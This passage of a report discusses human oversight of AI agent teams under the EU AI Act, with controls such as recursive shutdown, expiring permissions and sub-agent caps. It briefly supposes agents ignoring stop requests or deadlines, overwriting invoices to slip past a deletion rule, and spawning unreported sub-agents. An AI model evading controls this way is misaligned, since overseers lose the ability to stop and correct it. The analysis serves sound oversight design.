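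| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Time to intervene before an action takes effect, or a reliable way to undo it |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control that reaches every agent |

Selective review can probably satisfy Article 14, because the general rule does not require a person to approve each output. The article requires this only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This special rule would be less necessary if the general rule already required approval of every output.

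However, a company can't comply just by reviewing a fixed share of actions. In the university example, if the agents confidently ranked applicants from one kind of school too low, an officer who reviewed only the agents' least confident rankings would need a random audit to notice. Applicants already rejected would also need a way to have their rejections reversed.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is difficult to achieve with agents. An automatic emergency stop requires someone to specify the danger in advance, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to. The lack of a safe state is the more serious problem for Article 14, because a person can press a stop button when an unanticipated danger appears, but pressing it won't recover a payment or a sent message.

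They also argue that providers must design oversight measures but deployers don't have to implement them. The European Commission's *Article 26* makes this debatable. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article also preserves their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that deployers will implement those measures. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

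*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts during use in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers begin by making a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered through the product laws in Annex I.

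The Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed where some of the rules apply. Machinery, which includes many industrial robots, will get its AI requirements through separate machinery law. The Commission can also limit the application of Article 14 to other products covered by laws that provide at least equal protection. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could give companies a reason to launch systems early and then avoid major changes.

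The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act has no separate category for agents, but that its existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat complex and agentic systems as a whole, and a provider can't avoid high-risk status by adding human oversight. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns that a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

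According to Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and enabling end users to act responsibly. The framework gives more weight to what happens before an agent starts than Article 14 of the AI Act does, though the Act has other requirements for that stage.

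### Approval, effective intervention and advance limits

A law could require a person to approve every action, or require the company to keep human intervention effective. Mandatory approval is easy to verify because each action has a named person who agreed to it. But a rule that counted approvals would have treated the dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's study as properly supervised.

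A duty to keep intervention effective is closer to what matters but harder to enforce. A company could easily declare its own oversight effective, so a regulator would need measurements, such as the share of planted errors the supervisor catches and the number of actions that take effect before the supervisor stops the team. If the maintenance supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the team, about 17 more actions will run. That may be acceptable for file edits but not for payments. The best rule is probably to require approval for irreversible, high-stakes actions and effective intervention for the rest. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend placing checkpoints before consequential changes, because a checkpoint after a payment can't prevent it.

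Limits set in advance can reduce the work required for either kind of review. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. A rule that no agent may delete invoices applies to all 800 actions, including those nobody reviews, and doesn't depend on how tired the supervisor is. If writing and testing a set of limits takes four hours and prevents two errors a day, the time saved on repairs alone makes up for those four hours in eight working days.

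Advance limits only work against problems that someone has foreseen. A rule against deleting invoices doesn't stop an agent from overwriting them with blank files. Runtime review can catch this, but only if the action reaches the reviewer. The two methods work best together, with people using what they find in reviews and audits to revise the limits.

### Teams that cross organisations

A company can stop its own agents, but it may not have the authority to stop another company's agent that one of them has given work to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government funded but that doesn't commit it to any policy, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure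 with no central authority. The controls that a company can apply by itself become weaker from each setting to the next.

Suppose a maintenance agent asks a supplier's agent to update a payment service, and the supplier's agent starts two sub-agents. If the supervisor stops only the maintenance agent, the other three may carry on. Recursive shutdown passes the stop down the whole chain:

1. Each agent keeps a list of the agents to which it has given work.
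2. When it receives a stop request, it accepts no new work and forwards the request to everyone on the list.
3. Each recipient brings its current action to a safe point, gives up its permissions and does the same.
4. Confirmations travel back up, so the supervisor can see which agents haven't stopped.

This fails if one company's system is offline or does not act on the request. Stopping immediately can also do damage, for example if an agent has taken money from one account but not yet added it to another. The companies therefore have to agree beforehand on a safe stopping point for each kind of work.

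Time limits provide a backup that works even if a stop request doesn't reach the agent. Each permission expires after a set period unless the company that granted it renews it. With a limit of 30 minutes and an action every 4.8 minutes, an agent that misses the request can take about six more actions. A shorter limit would reduce that number but interrupt long tasks more often. The system that receives the agent's commands has to enforce the expiry, because a faulty agent might ignore the deadline.

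Caps on sub-agents prevent a team from growing beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. A cap for each agent isn't enough, because if every agent may start three others, four generations can add 120 agents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Giving the first agent a total allowance of, say, 12 to divide among its sub-agents is safer, because the team can never exceed 13. But an agent may run out of sub-agents on an unexpectedly large task and have to request more. Another company could also start extra agents without reporting them, so the cap needs a contract and some means of inspection.

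Where companies share rules, they can make all three controls a condition of participation. In an open environment, nobody can require a stranger's agents to obey a stop request, so a company can rely only on what it controls, mainly its own permissions, spending limits and choice of partners. The EU's AI Act helps in some cases. As amended, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and most of its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. That agreement would be a natural place for shutdown arrangements.

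### Operators with weak models and little time

These arrangements are all harder for an organisation that can afford neither a strong model nor much review. Suppose a small charity uses a cheap agent for 100 actions a day. The agent is right 80% of the time, and an employee can review ten actions and correct 80% of the errors among them. If the ten are chosen at random, 81.6% of all actions will be correct after review. Even if all ten were errors, the figure would rise only to 88%, so the charity could not reach a 93% target just by improving how it selects actions for review.

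The charity can still narrow what the agent does. If the agent is right 95% of the time on 40 routine, reversible actions, the charity can let it handle those and leave the other 60 to people, though this gives up much of the benefit of automation. Charities could also share a reviewer or an automated check, but they would then share its blind spots and have to let outsiders see some of their data.

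The strongest argument for lighter rules is that demanding ones could leave only large companies able to use agents. People who depend on a small charity might then get slower service, or none. But an agent that wrongly refuses an applicant help does as much harm at a small charity as at a large one. The European Union has partly accepted the case for lighter rules. The Digital Omnibus lets smaller providers use simplified technical documentation and adapt their quality management to their size, but it doesn't exempt small deployers from Article 26.

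Some of what Article 26 requires takes little work. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes convincing evidence of oversight as a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a clear trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A charity could write most of this on one page. Finding time for the reviewer is harder, so providers that sell to small organisations should restrict their agents by default and let customers loosen the limits once they have shown that they can supervise the work.
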